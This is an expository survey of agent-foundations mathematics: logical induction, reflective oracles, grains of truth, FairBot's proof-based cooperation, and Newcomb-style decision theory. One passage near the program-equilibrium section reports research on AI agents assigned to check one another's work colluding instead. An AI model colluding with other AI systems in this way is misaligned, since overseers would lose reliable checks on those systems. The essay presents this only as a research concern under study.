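The post *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* works through sentences like G, the claim that the agent's probability for G is below one half, under this rule. A probability of 0.3 still fails, because the agent would be certain that its probability was between 0.2 and 0.4, and therefore certain of G. But a probability of one half is now consistent. The agent is certain that its probability for G lies between 0.49 and 0.51, between 0.4999 and 0.5001, and so on for ever narrower intervals around one half. None of these intervals settles whether the probability is below one half, so the agent can assign G a probability of one half.

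A graph shows why a little imprecision is enough. Its horizontal axis is the agent's probability for G, and its vertical axis is the probability the agent should give G after noticing that number. A stable belief would be a point where the graph meets the diagonal. With exact self-knowledge there is no such point, because the graph stays at 1 until one half and then jumps to 0, passing from above the diagonal to below it. The weaker rule permits any value from 0 to 1 at exactly one half, which fills the gap with a vertical line that crosses the diagonal. The four researchers used Shizuo Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to find such a crossing for all sentences at once.

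Their proof shows that suitable probabilities exist but gives no way to calculate them. The agent also can't be certain that it follows the rule. Let H be the sentence "The agent's probability for H is below 1". If that probability were below 1, the rule would make the agent certain that it was, and so certain of H, which would make the probability 1. So the probability must be exactly 1. An agent that was certain that it followed both the rule and the laws of probability could work through this argument itself. It would conclude that its probability for H is 1 and that H is therefore false, so it would have to give H probability 0, which is a contradiction. As with the Löbian obstacle, the agent has a good property that it cannot fully confirm.

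In *How to express self-referential probability*, Catrin Campbell-Moore adapts Saul Kripke's theory of truth, in which some sentences stay undecided, and gives some self-referential sentences a range of probabilities instead of a single value. This avoids the contradiction, but the range can be everything from 0 to 1, which is little help to an agent that has to decide whether to bet.

### A market in mathematical sentences

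Garrabrant and colleagues wanted probabilities that a program could calculate. Their theory, *logical induction*, is still a standard reference, and the survey *Math for AI safety* (2026) presents it to mathematicians as one answer to logical uncertainty.

Each day in this theory, a theorem prover adds to a list of proved sentences, and the reasoner sets a price between zero and one dollar for each sentence of arithmetic. A share in a sentence is worth a dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 10 cents means a probability of 10%. The reasoner must buy and sell shares at the prices it sets.

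A *trader* is a program that looks at the prices each day and decides what to buy and sell. Its running time on day n may grow no faster than some fixed power of n, so it can think for longer each day but can't calculate everything. To value a trader's shares, one considers every way of assigning "true" and "false" to sentences that simple logic has not yet ruled out, given the theorems proved so far. The trader *exploits* the market if there is a limit to what it could lose on these valuations but no limit to what it could gain. **A logical inductor is a reasoner whose prices no such trader can exploit.**

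Suppose the reasoner always charged 50 cents for "1 + 1 = 2". A trader could buy one share every day, and would be at risk only until the prover reached that theorem. From then on it would make 50 cents a day. A trader can also profit without knowing which sentences are true. If "the digit is a 7" costs 40 cents and "the digit is not a 7" costs 50, it can buy one of each for 90 cents and be sure of getting a dollar back. The bookmaker who calculated one digit no longer counts against the reasoner, because she could not keep winning with limited computing time.

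Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a program can calculate prices that meet this criterion. Each day the program adds another trader to a fund, which eventually includes every possible trader. It gives later traders smaller stakes and holds each to a budget, so that none can lose an unlimited amount. It then searches for prices at which the whole fund makes almost no profit.

Such prices might not exist if traders could react abruptly. For the sentence "The price of this sentence today is below 50 cents", a trader that bought at any price under 50 cents and sold at any price from 50 cents up would trade at every price. The theory therefore requires a trader's orders to change gradually as prices change, so that at some price between buying and selling, the trader does neither. This removes the jump in the graph for G, much as the 2013 rule did.

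### What a logical inductor learns

A logical inductor's prices converge, since otherwise a trader could keep buying low and selling high. Their limits obey the laws of probability, and every theorem's price approaches a dollar.

The inductor can also recognize patterns long before the prover confirms them. For example, a very slow program might output 0, 1 or 2 on every input without there being any general proof that it does. The only way to prove it for the nth input is to run the program, which may take far longer than n days. The inductor's price on day n for "the nth output is 0, 1 or 2" still approaches a dollar, because otherwise a trader could profit by buying underpriced shares and waiting for the proofs. Similarly, if no trader can predict the digits of pi, the criterion requires the day-n price of "the nth digit is a 7" to approach 10 cents, an answer that ordinary probability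 theory forbids.

An inductor that uses Peano arithmetic also learns to rely on it. On day n, the inductor assigns a probability to the claim that no proof up to a certain length contains a contradiction. That probability approaches 1 as n increases, whatever rule is used to calculate the length from n and however fast the lengths grow.

For sentences like G, the theory has a separate version for each day n, such as "The price of this sentence on day n is below 80 cents". The price on day n approaches 80 cents and gets so close that no trader can tell which side it will fall on. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to a friend with a precise brain scanner asking how likely you are to give this very claim a probability below 80% at 10 a.m. tomorrow. If you grow confident that you will, you have a reason to doubt the claim, and if you grow confident that you won't, you have a reason to believe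 it, so your probability moves towards 80%.

The theorem on self-trust concerns what the inductor would believe now if it learned what it will believe later. Roughly,

$$P_{\text{now}}(\varphi \mid P_{\text{later}}(\varphi) > p) \gtrsim p.$$

If it supposes that it will eventually give a sentence a probability above 95%, then under that supposition it already gives the sentence about 95% or more, even if the sentence now looks unlikely. The dam's controller could not trust its successor's proofs in this way.

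This trust needs an exception. Let φ be the sentence "My later probability for φ will be below one half". Supposing that the later probability will be one half or more implies that φ is false, so the inductor should not defer to its later self on that supposition. The theorem allows for this by replacing the sharp cutoff at p with a gradual one. The inductor then defers to its later self in ordinary cases, but can still do better when the supposition reveals whether a paradoxical sentence is true.

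### Guarantees that never come due

All these results describe what happens eventually. The criterion forbids unlimited profits but allows any finite amount, so an inductor can make any finite number of mistakes. It would still be a logical inductor if its prices for the first billion days were replaced with nonsense. Garrabrant and colleagues mention that on day 17 an inductor might give a probability of 1% to a sentence but 12% to both that sentence and a second one being true. The probability of the second given the first would then be 1,200%.

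No program can calculate, for every sentence, how many days to wait before trusting its price. Suppose a program could take any sentence and any threshold below a dollar, such as 99 or 99.9 cents, and name a day after which the price would stay above that threshold if the sentence was a theorem. We could then search for a proof of the sentence while checking whether its price was ever below a threshold after the day named for it. If the sentence is a theorem, the search finds a proof. If it isn't, its price approaches a value below a dollar, so the check eventually finds a price that is too low. We could therefore decide whether any given sentence is a theorem, which would solve the halting problem.

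Logical induction shows that a program can develop coherent beliefs about all of arithmetic and about its own beliefs, but not how good those beliefs are on any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues describe the running time as "abysmal" and add that the algorithm has no way to prioritize the questions that matter for a decision.

A later theory, *bounded inductive rationality*, drops the assumption of logical omniscience for choices as well as beliefs. Its agents make repeated decisions using hypotheses that each recommend an option and predict its reward. They must test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow those that earn the high rewards they predict. Like the earlier theory, this one describes what happens in the long run. Suppose an agent must repeatedly choose between 15 cents and a ticket that pays a dollar if some distant digit of pi is a 7. A hypothesis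 that predicts 50 cents per ticket will keep overestimating the reward, so the agent learns to value a ticket at about 10 cents and takes the 15 cents.

Some researchers have adapted the idea of a limited trader from long-run theory to machine learning. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) uses bounded Dutch books as a training objective for language models, with an adversary that can learn to bet against inconsistencies in a model's probabilities. This training can make a model more consistent against the bets the adversary finds, but the theorems about all of arithmetic do not carry over.

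### Best guesses from incomplete arguments

A logical inductor comes to assign a high probability to a pattern because it has held so far. Mathematicians often have an argument for expecting a pattern, even without a proof. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) tried to make such arguments precise in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*.

The main example is the number of twin primes, which are primes two apart, such as 11 and 13. Near 10,000, about one number in nine is prime. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were unrelated, both would hold for about one x in 85, which suggests roughly one pair of twin primes between 10,000 and 10,100. There are four, which is more than is typical for a range of that size. The argument treats the two facts as independent because nobody has given a reason to connect them. A new reason can adjust the estimate or overturn it. If x is prime and greater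 than 2, then x + 2 is odd, which makes it more likely to be prime. The same method also predicts about as many pairs of primes one apart, but 2 and 3 are the only such pair, because one of any two neighbouring numbers is even.

A *heuristic estimator* is a program that takes a quantity and a set of arguments about it and returns a best guess. Christiano and colleagues want its guesses to add up correctly, to agree with proofs, and to stay the same when irrelevant or repeated arguments are added. When the arguments give no reason to connect two quantities, the guess for their product should be the product of their guesses.

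These demands are hard to meet. One simple estimator returns the midpoint between the best proven lower and upper bounds on a quantity. Let A and B each be 0 or 1, and suppose that nobody can prove anything more about them. The estimator returns one half for each of AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B). Exactly one of these products equals 1 and the rest equal 0, so their sum is 1, but the four estimates add up to 2. In 2022 Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator that had all the properties they wanted.

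They also suggested that a heuristic estimator may be able to trust itself. Löb's theorem stops a formal system from doing so, but an estimator only has to make a best guess about its own errors. If it had no argument that its guesses ran too high or too low, it could reasonably estimate that its errors average out to zero, and revise that estimate if someone pointed out a pattern in them. Without an estimator to examine, it is hard to tell whether this would work, and sentences like G would be an obvious place to look for problems.

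### What no program can do

*At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) proves that no program can calculate probabilities for all sentences of arithmetic while obeying the laws of probability exactly and giving every theorem probability 1. No computer can therefore be logically omniscient, even with unlimited time for each question.

Suppose a program could calculate, to any precision, coherent probabilities for all sentences of arithmetic, giving every theorem of Peano arithmetic probability 1. A machine could then go through the sentences in order and accept either each sentence or its negation, always keeping the joint probability of everything accepted above 0. One of the two choices always allows this, because their joint probabilities with the sentences already accepted add up to the probability of those sentences, which is above 0. The machine can find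 such a choice by calculating both probabilities more and more precisely until one is clearly above 0. The accepted sentences never contradict each other, since a contradiction has probability 0, and they include every theorem, since the negation of a theorem also has probability 0. The machine would therefore list a consistent set of sentences that contains Peano arithmetic and settles every question in it. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem shows that no machine can do this, so no such program exists.

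The result also rules out any program that computes the probabilities Christiano and his co-authors described in 2013, since those give every theorem probability 1. A designer can escape it by covering fewer sentences, such as only those that a finite calculation can check, but Mercier and colleagues consider that restriction draconian. They also show that probabilities for all sentences exist if a program only has to approach them, without ever knowing how close it has come. A logical inductor's prices approach probabilities of this kind. Mercier and colleagues regard such probabilities as useless in practice, because "a miss here is as good as a mile". That seems too harsh for logical induction, which at least ensures that no efficient trader can profit from the misses forever. But logical induction sets no deadline for its prices to become accurate, and an agent that has to act today might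 reasonably want one.

A further condition, due to Haim Gaifman, requires the probability of "every number has this property" to be the limit of the probabilities that the first ten numbers have it, the first hundred, and so on. Arithmetic can prove or disprove any claim that a finite calculation can check, so true claims of that sort get probability 1 and false ones get 0. Gaifman's condition extends this, one "every" or "some" at a time, to all sentences of arithmetic, so a sentence would have probability 1 exactly when it is true. By Tarski's theorem, such probabilities cannot even be defined by a formula of arithmetic, so no program can calculate them.

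A logical inductor must fail Gaifman's condition, for example on the consistency of Peano arithmetic. For each number, the inductor's probability that the number does not encode a proof of a contradiction approaches 1. But its probability that no number encodes such a proof approaches a limit below 1, because the axioms can't rule out that some number does.

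## Can an agent predict a world that contains its equals?

The sentence G caused trouble because it referred to the probability the agent assigned to it. Other agents can cause the same kind of trouble, because their actions may depend on what they expect the agent to do. For example, a shop that sets its prices by predicting a rival's prices may have a rival that is also trying to predict the shop's.

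AIXI, Hutter's ideal learner, treats each world that a computer could simulate as a program and gives it a starting weight of $2^{-K}$, where K is the length in bits of the program's shortest description. A program that takes ten more bits to describe starts with about a thousandth of the weight. After each observation, AIXI moves weight towards the programs that predicted it well. If a computer could simulate the true world, AIXI's predictions of what it will observe converge to the truth, and its total error is at most proportional to the true world's K.

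No program can predict every world that contains its equals. Take any program that predicts the next digit in a sequence of 0s and 1s. A second program can run this predictor and always output the digit to which it gives the lower probability. The resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor never gives the next digit a probability above one half, so it never learns the sequence. AIXI, a theoretical agent, does learn every computable sequence, so it must be uncomputable.

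AIXI's hypotheses include some worlds whose probabilities a program can only approach from below. But *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) points out that AIXI's own behaviour is not even *limit-computable*, which means that no program can produce guesses that converge to the right answer, let alone tell how close its latest guess is. A world that contains a second AIXI is therefore missing from the first one's hypotheses, and the guarantee of learning doesn't apply there.

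### Two perfect predictors

In the game of *matching pennies*, two players each show one side of a coin. The matcher wins if the sides are the same, and the evader wins if they differ. Suppose each player is a program that uses no randomness, predicts the other perfectly and picks the winning side. The two sides would then have to be both the same and different, so two such players can't exist together. If each tries to predict the other by simulating it, each has to simulate the other's simulation of itself, and so on, so neither ever finishes.

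The contradiction disappears if each player shows heads with probability one half. Each can then know the other's probabilities exactly. These strategies form a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that neither player could do better by switching alone. But it isn't obvious why players would reach this equilibrium. When one player chooses heads or tails with equal probability, both options are equally good for the other, so a player that only wants to win has no reason to choose randomly.

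In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that players who repeat a game forever will eventually predict one another accurately and play approximately as in a Nash equilibrium. Kalai and Lehrer assumed that the players maximize their expected payoffs and that each gives a probability above zero to the strategies the others actually use. The second assumption is called the *grain of truth*. The grain of truth problem is to find a large set of strategies that also contains the best responses of players who don't know which strategies in the set the others are using.

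It is easy to find small sets of strategies that contain their own best responses. In the *prisoner's dilemma*, two players each cooperate or defect. Each receives 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, but if only one defects, that player receives 3 and the other receives 0. Suppose they repeat this game and consider only strategies of the form "cooperate until round t or until the other player defects, then defect forever". Whatever a player believes about the other's t, its best response has the same form. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) note in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that if the set also includes the strategy of copying the other player's last move, a player's best response may be outside the set. Adding that response to the set changes what the other player should expect, and therefore the other player's best response, which may also be outside the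 set.

### What Nachbar and Foster and Young ruled out

John Nachbar showed in 1997 and 2005 that no set of strategies can have four attractive properties at once. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, summarize his conditions. The game repeats forever, no action is always at least as good as the alternatives, and a player does worse by having to show its action first than by seeing the other player's action first. Matching pennies is such a game. The four properties are:

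- Players learn to predict each other.
- The set is closed under simple changes to a strategy, such as swapping heads and tails.
- For every strategy that randomizes, the set contains one that doesn't, and that only takes actions to which the original gives more than some fixed minimum probability.
- Every player always has a nearly best response in the set.

Matching pennies shows roughly how these properties conflict. The set contains a nearly best response for the matcher (fourth property) and a version of it without randomness that does about as well (third property). The set also contains an evader that works out what this version will do and shows the other side (second property), so a matcher using this version loses every round. But the matcher learns to predict the evader (first property), so a nearly best response should win almost every round.

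In 2001 Dean Foster and H. Peyton Young reached a similar conclusion by adding a small random amount, drawn from a continuous range, to each payoff. A rational player randomizes only when two actions are equally good, and the added amounts make the probability of an exact tie zero, so the players almost certainly don't randomize. In matching pennies, this means that either they fail to predict each other, or one of them can predict the other but doesn't take advantage of it.

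### An oracle that can toss a coin

Extra computing power does not solve the problem by itself. Computer scientists often imagine giving a program an *oracle*, a device that answers questions no program can answer, such as whether another program halts. As Kusum (2026) explains in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, a program with a strong enough oracle can calculate the best predictions about worlds without oracles. But calculating the best predictions about worlds that may contain that same oracle requires a stronger one, and so on without end.

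Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, replaced this hierarchy with a single oracle that answers questions about programs that use the same oracle. Each question names a program, an input and a fraction p, and asks whether the program outputs 1 on that input with probability greater than p. A *reflective oracle* follows three rules:

1. If the program outputs 1 with probability greater than p, the oracle answers yes.
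2. If the program outputs 0 with probability greater than 1 − p, the oracle answers no.
3. In all other cases, the oracle may give either answer or choose at random.

The third rule covers programs that output 1 with probability exactly p. It also covers some programs that may run forever without an output. For these, the oracle can in effect assign the missing probability to 0 or 1 arbitrarily.

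A program can query the oracle about whether its own output will be 1 with probability greater than one half, and then do the opposite. If the oracle always answers yes, the program always outputs 0, so the answer should have been no. If the oracle always answers no, the program always outputs 1, so the answer should have been yes. But if the oracle tosses a fair coin, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, and the third rule allows a coin toss in that case. No other answer is consistent. Randomness fills a gap here much as a little imprecision did in the graph for G. The 2015 proof that reflective oracles exist also relies on a fixed-point theorem.

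The players of matching pennies can use such an oracle instead of simulating each other. The matcher asks whether the evader shows heads with probability above one half, and shows heads if the answer is yes and tails otherwise. The evader asks the same about the matcher, and shows tails if the answer is yes and heads otherwise. If the matcher's probability of heads were above one half, the evader would always show tails, so the matcher would always show tails too, a contradiction. A probability below one half leads to a similar contradiction. The oracle must therefore answer each player yes or no with equal probability, and the players reach the Nash equilibrium even though neither was told to randomize.

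### How the oracle supplies a grain of truth

Leike and colleagues used a reflective oracle to build an agent like AIXI. They list every program that can use the oracle and treat each one as a possible world. When a program might never answer, the oracle fills in the missing probability. The agent gives each world a starting weight, as AIXI does. A program can find any of these worlds' probabilities as precisely as it needs by asking the oracle about one threshold after another. A program with the oracle can therefore predict at least as well as the weighted mixture of worlds, so the agent's own predictor is in the list.

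The agent's choices must be in the list too. A program can calculate the expected rewards of two actions ever more precisely without discovering whether they are exactly equal, so it might never choose. Suppose the expected rewards are a and b, with rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. Leike and colleagues construct a program that outputs 1 with probability (a − b + 1)/2, which is above one half exactly when the first action is better. The agent queries the oracle about whether this probability is above one half, and takes the first action if the answer is yes and the second if it is no. In a tie the oracle may give either answer, but both actions are then equally good. The whole agent is now a program that uses the oracle, so the worlds each agent considers include computable worlds with several such agents.

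This set of strategies lacks Nachbar's third property. We can number all the programs that use the oracle and define a strategy that, in round t, uses the oracle to find which side program t is more likely to show, then shows the other side. If program t doesn't randomize, its action in round t always differs from this strategy's. So no program without randomness can stand in for this strategy in every round.

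Foster and Young's result doesn't apply because the payoffs must be computable, and a number drawn from a continuous range almost certainly isn't computable. Their "almost all payoffs" therefore excludes every payoff that could be written into a program. Wyeth and colleagues argue that in computable games, the oracle can choose what to say about programs that never answer, which lets it make two actions exactly equal in value when the players need to randomize. This escape is legitimate but delicate, since it depends on exact ties.

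### What is computable in the limit

No reflective oracle is computable. If a program could calculate the oracle's answers, the contrary program described above could calculate them too instead of asking the oracle. It would then do the opposite with certainty, and the coin toss could no longer prevent a contradiction.

Leike and colleagues showed that some reflective oracles are limit-computable. Their program numbers all possible questions, and at stage k it searches for a consistent table of approximate answers to the first k questions. It checks a table's consistency by running the programs involved for k steps. If no consistent table extends the previous one, it goes back and changes an earlier table. Because a reflective oracle exists, an endless sequence of consistent tables exists too, each extending the last. Each stage has only finitely many possible tables, so the program can return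 to it only finitely often, and every table eventually stops changing.

With such an oracle, the best strategies in any computable game are also limit-computable. Surprisingly, this makes an agent that can model its equals easier to approximate than AIXI, for which only choices within a fixed margin of the best are limit-computable.

Leike and colleagues stated that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem now applied to their agents, but did not prove it. Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the earlier paper, proved it for players who know which game they are playing and are uncertain only about one another. Players who don't know the game can keep using a poor strategy. In an example from 2016, one player repeats heads, heads, tails forever and the other always shows heads. The second player wins only a third of the time and could easily do better. But it started out nearly certain that it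 would lose all future reward if it ever changed its routine, so it never does and never learns otherwise. A method called *Thompson sampling* avoids this problem. The player picks a possible world at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that world were real, and then picks again. Some limit-computable players that use this method approach a Nash equilibrium in every computable game.

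All these results require the players to consult the same oracle, and Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to see what would justify that assumption. The shared oracle determines which equilibrium the players will reach, which is part of what they were supposed to learn. For example, two people walking towards each other in a corridor might each want to choose the same side as the other, left or right. Each asks the oracle what the other will do and copies it. An oracle that predicts "left" for both is consistent, and so is one that predicts "right" for both. If the two people consult different oracles, one can be told "left" and the other "right", and they will collide even though both follow their predictions perfectly.

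### Agents that also predict themselves

These agents predict a world that contains other agents, but still treat their own choices as coming from outside it. Meulemans and colleagues place the agent inside the world. Each of the agent's hypotheses is a whole universe that generates its actions as well as its observations, so the agent is uncertain about what it will do. An ordinary AIXI-style predictor can't do this properly, because the agent's own behaviour would again be missing from its hypotheses. With a reflective oracle, the hypotheses include universes that contain such agents.

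Meulemans and colleagues also propose a different oracle, the *reflective universal inductor*. It answers questions about the predictions of one weighted mixture of universes, and the universes in the mixture can consult it. Unlike a reflective oracle, it gives no weight to the missing probability of programs that never answer. But all the agents must start with the same weights, and each may ask only a limited number of questions per action, which rules out perfect planning over an endless future. An agent can still plan further ahead and more accurately as time passes. Meulemans and colleagues prove that such an inductor exists but not that it is unique. They also show that a grain of truth is not always enough, because for any fixed number of steps that an agent looks ahead, there are starting weights and a computable world for which it never settles on its best response.

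Reflective oracles can also help when part of the world can't be predicted. Suppose that every second digit in a sequence repeats the one before it, while the other digits follow no computable rule. AIXI's kind of predictor can fail to learn this pattern. Kusum shows that the best predictor with a reflective oracle does learn it. Because hypotheses can use the predictor's own forecasts, one of them applies the rule to the repeated digits and copies the predictor's forecasts for the rest. The predictor can't do much worse in total than any of its hypotheses, so it has to learn the repeated digits.

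### Programs that cooperate by proof

Self-reference can also help agents cooperate. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a player gains 1 by defecting whatever the other player does, so the standard prediction is that both will defect. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz studied a version in which each player submits a program that can read the other's source code. A *program equilibrium* is a pair of programs in which neither player would do better by submitting a different one. For example, a program could cooperate only if the other program's text is identical to its own. Two copies of it cooperate, and a player who replaces their copy with a program that defects receives 1 instead of 2. But the arrangement is fragile, because the program would defect against a copy with one extra comment.

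*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) analyses a more robust program called FairBot. FairBot searches all proofs of up to k characters for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, as long as k is large enough to include the short proof that it does. If FairBot's proof system is sound, it never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

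Two copies of FairBot cooperate when k is large enough, though this is harder to see. Each seems to need a proof that the other will cooperate before it can cooperate itself, so one would expect both searches to fail and both programs to defect. Critch reports that he and all of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he had seen try to predict the outcome got it wrong at first.

Let C be the sentence "FairBot cooperates with its copy". FairBot's code guarantees that if C has a proof of at most k characters, then C is true. This is the condition Löb's theorem requires, except for the limit on length. The proof of that theorem uses a self-referential sentence L, which here amounts to "if this sentence has a proof of at most j characters, then C", where j is much smaller than k.

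1. Suppose that L has a proof of at most j characters. The proof system can check it, and so can prove that L has such a proof.
2. L states that C follows from this, so combining the two proofs gives a proof of C.
3. If k is large enough compared with j, this proof of C has at most k characters. Both programs find a proof, both cooperate, and C is true.
4. Steps 1 to 3 have shown that if L has a proof of at most j characters, then C. That is L itself, so the steps amount to a proof of L.
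5. The proof of L is short, because even an enormous k takes few digits to write. When k is large, there is therefore a j big enough for the proof of L and still small enough for step 3.
6. So L does have a proof of at most j characters. By steps 1 to 3, both programs find a proof of C and cooperate.

Neither program has to cooperate first, because the proof is about what their code guarantees and doesn't go through their searches step by step. The theorem that stopped the dam's controller from trusting its successor also gives these two programs a reason to cooperate.

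Critch proved the same for any two programs that cooperate whenever they find a suitably short proof that the other will. The programs can be written in different languages and have different limits on proof length, if both limits are large enough. Two FairBots are also a program equilibrium, since FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. But two programs that always defect are also an equilibrium, so the theorem shows that cooperation is possible without showing that players would choose it. Searching every proof up to a useful length would take far too long on any real computer.

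In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) put this theory into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. They also studied programs that receive only partial information about each other, such as which family of AI models the other belongs to. They worry that AI agents assigned to check one another's work might cooperate instead, which would be collusion. In their experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, more information made more cooperation possible in equilibrium. It also led to more cooperation in an evolutionary model in which successful programs spread.

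## Is there one correct theory of how to decide?

Two copies of FairBot cooperate, although either would raise its payoff by 1 by defecting if the other's action stayed the same. Decision theorists disagree about whether a rational agent should treat the other's action as fixed when choosing its own. Their best-known test case is *Newcomb's problem*, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969.

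You are offered two boxes, an open one containing $1,000 and a closed one. You may take only the closed box or take both. Yesterday a predictor tried to predict your choice. It put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it expected you to take only that box, and left the closed box empty if it expected you to take both. The predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice people make, and you care only about the money.

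*Evidential decision theory* (EDT) is the rule of choosing the act that is the best news, given that you perform it. *Causal decision theory* (CDT) is the rule of choosing the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. Podgorski, in *Tournament Decision Theory*, writes the two rules so that they differ in a single term. If C ranges over the states of the world that you can't affect, such as the closed box being full, the value of an act A is

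$$\text{EDT: } \sum_C P(C \mid A)\,U(C, A) \qquad\qquad \text{CDT: } \sum_C P(C)\,U(C, A).$$

EDT uses the probability that the box is full, given your choice. Taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. A follower of EDT therefore takes one box, and would do the same with any predictor that is right more than 50.05% of the time.

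CDT uses your present probability that the box is full, because nothing you do now can change what the predictor did yesterday. If that probability is p, taking only that box is worth $1,000,000p on average, and taking both is worth $1,000,000p + $1,000. The second option is better by $1,000 whatever p is, so a follower of CDT takes both boxes and usually leaves with $1,000.

Nozick found that people were sure of their answers to Newcomb's problem but seemed "to divide almost evenly" (quoted in *Decision Theory FAQ*). In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of academic philosophers, about 39% favoured taking both boxes and 31% favoured taking only one. Podgorski reports that most decision theorists now favour taking both.

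### Trouble for both theories

Followers of CDT point to cases in which the difference between good news and good effects is more obvious. *Decision Theory FAQ* describes an imaginary gene that makes people likely to chew gum and also to die of throat abscesses. Chewing gum protects against the abscesses. Among people with the gene, 89% of chewers die of abscesses, compared with 99% of non-chewers. Among people without it, 8% of chewers and 11% of non-chewers do.

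Now suppose that nine in ten chewers have the gene, but only one in ten non-chewers do. About 81% of chewers then die, compared with about 20% of non-chewers. Under EDT's formula, chewing scores much worse than not chewing, even though it lowers everyone's risk.

Ellery Eells defended EDT in 1981 with the *tickle defence*. If the gene works by producing a craving for gum, you can notice the craving before you decide. Once you know about it, chewing tells you nothing more about your genes, so you should chew. Jordan Howard Sobel later showed that this defence doesn't make EDT agree with CDT in every case. In some versions of Newcomb's problem, the same reasoning also leads EDT's followers to take both boxes, which is awkward for anyone who likes EDT because its followers take only one.

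CDT has its own difficult cases. In one, Death has predicted which city you will be in tomorrow and will wait for you there. You can stay in Aleppo, where your friends and family live, or make a hard journey to Damascus. Podgorski gives these values:

| | Death is in Aleppo | Death is in Damascus |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Aleppo | 100 | 1,100 |
| Go to Damascus | 1,000 | 0 |

Death is almost never wrong, so you will almost certainly die wherever you go, and it seems better to die at home. EDT recommends staying, because staying is worth about 100 and going about 0. Under CDT, the answer depends on your probability q that Death is in Aleppo. Staying is worth 1,100 − 1,000q and going is worth 1,000q, so staying is better only if q is below 0.55. But the more certain you become that you will stay, the more certain you should be that Death is in Aleppo, and the better Damascus looks. As you lean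 towards Damascus, staying starts to look better again.

Frank Arntzenius and James Joyce proposed that such an agent should keep revising her beliefs until neither city looks better. Here that happens when she is 55% confident she will stay. Podgorski objects that this seems to answer a question about what to believe, when the agent wanted to know what to do.

### A vote among future selves

The counterexamples to each theory may not be an accident. *Decision-Theoretic Paradoxes as Voting Paradoxes* (Briggs, 2010) treats a decision rule as a voting rule. The voters are your possible future selves, one for each option, and each has just learned that you chose its option. They share your goals but differ in their beliefs about the world.

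In Newcomb's problem, the self who took one box is nearly certain that it was full, and thinks that taking both would have earned another $1,000. The self who took both is nearly certain that the closed box was empty, and is glad to have the $1,000. Both selves rate taking two boxes higher than taking one. A follower of CDT averages the two selves' ratings of each option, weighting each self by the present probability of becoming it. A follower of EDT considers only each self's rating of its own choice, and so compares $990,000 for one box with $11,000 for two.

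Briggs also considers *benchmark theory*, which *Gandalf's solution to the Newcomb problem* (Wedgwood, 2011) proposed as an alternative to both. In one simple version, each self compares the value of its own choice with the average value of the available options, as that self sees them. The self who stays in Aleppo gets 100 against an average of 550, a shortfall of 450. The self who goes to Damascus gets 0 against the same average, a shortfall of 550. Benchmark theory therefore favours staying, which is the intuitive answer. It also favours chewing gum and taking two boxes.

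Briggs proposed two conditions that any adequate decision rule should meet and proved that no rule can meet both. A three-door game shows how reasonable conditions can conflict. In the game, a nearly perfect predictor has put money behind the doors based on which one it expected you to choose.

| | Predicted door 1 | Predicted door 2 | Predicted door 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door 1 | $100 | $200 | $0 |
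| Door 2 | $0 | $100 | $200 |
| Door 3 | $200 | $0 | $100 |

A modest-sounding requirement for decision rules can be impossible to satisfy. Under this requirement, a rule must rank one door above another if you would prefer the first after choosing either of them. If you chose door 1, you would prefer it to door 2, by $100 to nothing. If you chose door 2, you would still prefer door 1, by $200 to $100. The rule must therefore rank door 1 above door 2. By the same reasoning, it must rank door 2 above door 3 and door 3 above door 1. No ranking can do all three, just as no ranking could satisfy every majority of the three friends choosing a restaurant.

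In *‘Decision-theoretic paradoxes as voting paradoxes’*, a LessWrong forum discussion of Briggs's paper, one commenter objected that the argument ignores cardinal information, meaning how strongly each self prefers one option to another. Some voting paradoxes do disappear when voters can report this. The reply was that Briggs's proof uses only the order in which the selves rank the options, but its conclusion also covers rules that use more information. For example, adding up the selves' ratings of the three doors gives each door $300, so the doors tie and door 1 still doesn't rank above door 2.

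Using the strength of preferences can introduce new problems. Podgorski adds a third city, Babylon, to the choice between Aleppo and Damascus. Going there is never better than staying in Aleppo and sometimes much worse, so adding it ought to make no difference. But it changes the averages that benchmark theory uses. Aleppo now falls short of its average by 300 and Damascus by only 200, so the theory favours Damascus. Podgorski proposes comparing options two at a time, like players in a tournament, and judging each by its overall results. This method treats the three doors alike, so it gives up the requirement that produced the cycle.

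How much the impossibility matters depends on what one already believes. Both future selves in Newcomb's problem prefer two boxes, so a person who takes one box has already rejected the demand in the door game. Briggs also thinks that in most real decisions the future selves all agree, and then every plausible rule gives the same answer.

### Deciding before you know

The *counterfactual mugging*, which Vladimir Nesov described in 2009, is a different kind of case that causes problems for both EDT and CDT. A trustworthy predictor tosses a fair coin, which lands heads, and asks you for $10. If the coin had landed tails, the predictor would have given you $100, provided it expected that you would have paid on heads.

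Paying will cost you $10 and bring you nothing. It also isn't evidence of anything good that you don't already know about, so followers of both CDT and EDT refuse. But before the toss, a policy of paying had an expected value of 0.5 × (−$10) + 0.5 × $100 = $45, while a policy of refusing had an expected value of $0.

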